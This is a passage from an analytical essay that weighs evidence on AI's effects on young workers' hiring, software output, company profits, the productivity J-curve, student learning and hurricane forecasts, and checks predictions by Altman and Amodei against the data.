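This doesn't rule out an AI effect in Canada, because US tariffs and rapid population growth may have hidden it by hitting less exposed jobs harder. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while separation rates have stayed about equal between the two groups. That looks like the American pattern, but the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT.

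The Danish study is better designed to isolate AI's effects because it measures whether people used chatbots, not just whether they could have. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and compared how users' and non-users' earnings and hours changed. If both groups had been on similar paths beforehand, a later difference would probably be an effect of AI. The study found almost no difference. An edition under its earlier title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for intensive users, early adopters and early-career jobs.

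However, a comparison of workers can easily miss people who were never hired, and the American and French changes appeared in hiring. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents became useful for much office work. Timing can't fully explain the different results, since ADP's records already showed a sizeable gap in 2024. Denmark may be different, or the ADP figures may exaggerate the change in the United States.

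AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some American occupations, and perhaps in some French ones, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Employers might also be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do soon, in which case hiring could recover if AI fell short of those expectations. None of the four studies found a fall in total employment that it could attribute to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), also describes the overall effect as uncertain.

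### More code, but not much more software

Programmers use AI more than most workers do, and their output is easier to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

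This is better evidence than developers' own estimates, which proved unreliable in METR's first trial. But a developer who has to produce twice as many pull requests can split one change into two. The firm also introduced the target and the AI tools together, so the study can't fully separate their effects. If the total number of changes doubles and the share reversed stays the same, the number reversed also doubles.

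MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise as much as coding activity either.

Some of the extra code may have made each release better, and download counts miss software that companies write for themselves. Still, the most likely explanation is that writing code was only one of several limits on how much useful software people produced. Someone also has to decide what to build, then review and test the code. Users have limited time too, so twice as many apps won't get twice as many downloads. A forecaster who used the amount of code to predict the benefit to customers would have been far too optimistic.

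Profits give a broader but cruder measure. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share had stopped rising. The share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the gains at those companies could still be growing. Profits can also miss gains that go to customers. If every company in an industry used AI to cut its costs by 10% and competition forced them all to cut prices, customers would benefit but profits might not change. This doesn't seem to be happening on a large scale in France, where Genre and Parpais found that firms don't expect their selling prices to fall much. Only 31% of the firms using AI said they had seen productivity gains.

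### Delayed gains or no gains

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives a reason to expect weak results at first. To use a major new technology well, a company has to train people, redesign jobs and reorganise its data. Economic statistics include the cost of this work but mostly leave out the know-how it creates. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are investing and too high when the investment pays off, so its graph is shaped like a J.

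For example, suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The company adopts AI, and ten of them spend a year reorganising the work, so output falls to 90. The next year all 100 work on production again and make 115 units. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, although the lasting gain is 15%.

Some of the evidence looks like the early part of a productivity J-curve, before the gains from a new technology appear. Danish employers created new tasks in overseeing AI and integrating it into their work, but average pay and hours did not measurably change. French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment.

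Any disappointing technology can fit the J-curve for a while, and its supporters can always say that the gains are coming. If the J-curve is the right explanation, gains should appear first at the companies that started early and reorganised the most, and they should grow with time. A company that has only bought chatbot subscriptions shouldn't expect a delayed gain, because it isn't building anything that could make it more productive later. By the end of 2024, even Danish workplaces that had invested substantially showed no effect on earnings or hours. This is only slight evidence against a delay, because a company can become more productive without changing either.

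To measure AI's effect on productivity, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after they adopted it. Statistics Canada (2026) found that the higher productivity of Canadian AI adopters was associated with innovation and wider investment in digital technology. Such companies might have become more productive than others without AI, so a simple comparison of users and non-users could show a gain even if AI contributed nothing.

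The French firms' expectations provide a useful deadline. If only about a third of AI users report productivity gains in 2029, and the share of companies reporting any effect on profit is still around 37%, it will be much harder to believe that the gains are only delayed. However, AI keeps changing, and a company that has just reorganised around one generation may have to start again for the next, which could keep it at the bottom of the J-curve for years.

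### Schools

Research on AI in education has grown quickly, but very little of it can show whether AI helps students learn. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which 52 (about 3%) could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

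This result is plausible because a student who gets a finished essay from a chatbot skips the practice the essay was meant to provide. AI can raise homework marks while students learn less, so schools can easily misread their own data, and studies have to test students later without AI. Studies also have to assign AI use at random, or closely approximate that, because students who choose to use a tutoring program may already be more motivated.

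School districts have had to set rules on AI without good evidence. In September, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Comparing results across districts with different rules could help, although students can still use AI at home. For now, the research supports neither Kurzweil's prediction that simulated teachers would do most of the teaching nor the view that AI always harms learning.

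### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting provides some of the clearest evidence of a benefit. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts up to 6 September this season and found that it predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

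Many of the obstacles to using AI elsewhere hardly exist in storm forecasting, which has a combination of advantages that few other professions share. Anyone can check a forecast against the storm within days, so nobody has to rely on the developer's claims. The center already compared several models before issuing a forecast, so it could add another without reorganising its work. People along the coast receive the improved forecast through the same warnings as before and don't have to learn to use AI.

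Even so, this measures only accuracy. An extra day's warning should help people evacuate and protect their homes, but how many lives it saves also depends on whether they believe the warning and have somewhere to go.

### Promises and warnings for the same years

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. His forecast was roughly right for programming, if a little early. There is much less sign of such a change outside software, and the profit surveys suggest that most companies have not yet seen a material change.

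Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. The gap for young Americans in exposed occupations widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by the middle of 2030. This projection favors Amodei's warning, since it attributes the entire gap to AI and treats slower hiring as lost jobs. The gap would therefore have to widen considerably faster for his warning to come true, but the warning doesn't look absurd, and better AI could speed up the widening.

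The more modest job predictions in *AI 2027* have done better, since the American payroll data at least fit their direction.

All these comparisons leave out several important effects. Payroll records show that an employer hired fewer graduates, but not whether the rest found work at a new company, stayed in education or gave up looking. Output figures don't count time that employees save with AI and keep for themselves, and they are a poor guide to whether AI has made a report or a legal contract better or worse. Nobody has good long-run evidence on how AI companions affect friendship and loneliness, partly because lonely people may be more likely to use them.

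AI's effect on skill may take the longest to measure. Junior lawyers and programmers have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI now does fastest. If they learn less as a result, their employers may not notice until these workers are senior and responsible for catching the AI's mistakes. Researchers could find out sooner by randomly varying how much new staff use AI and testing them without it several years later, but they would have to start before nearly every new employee relied on it.
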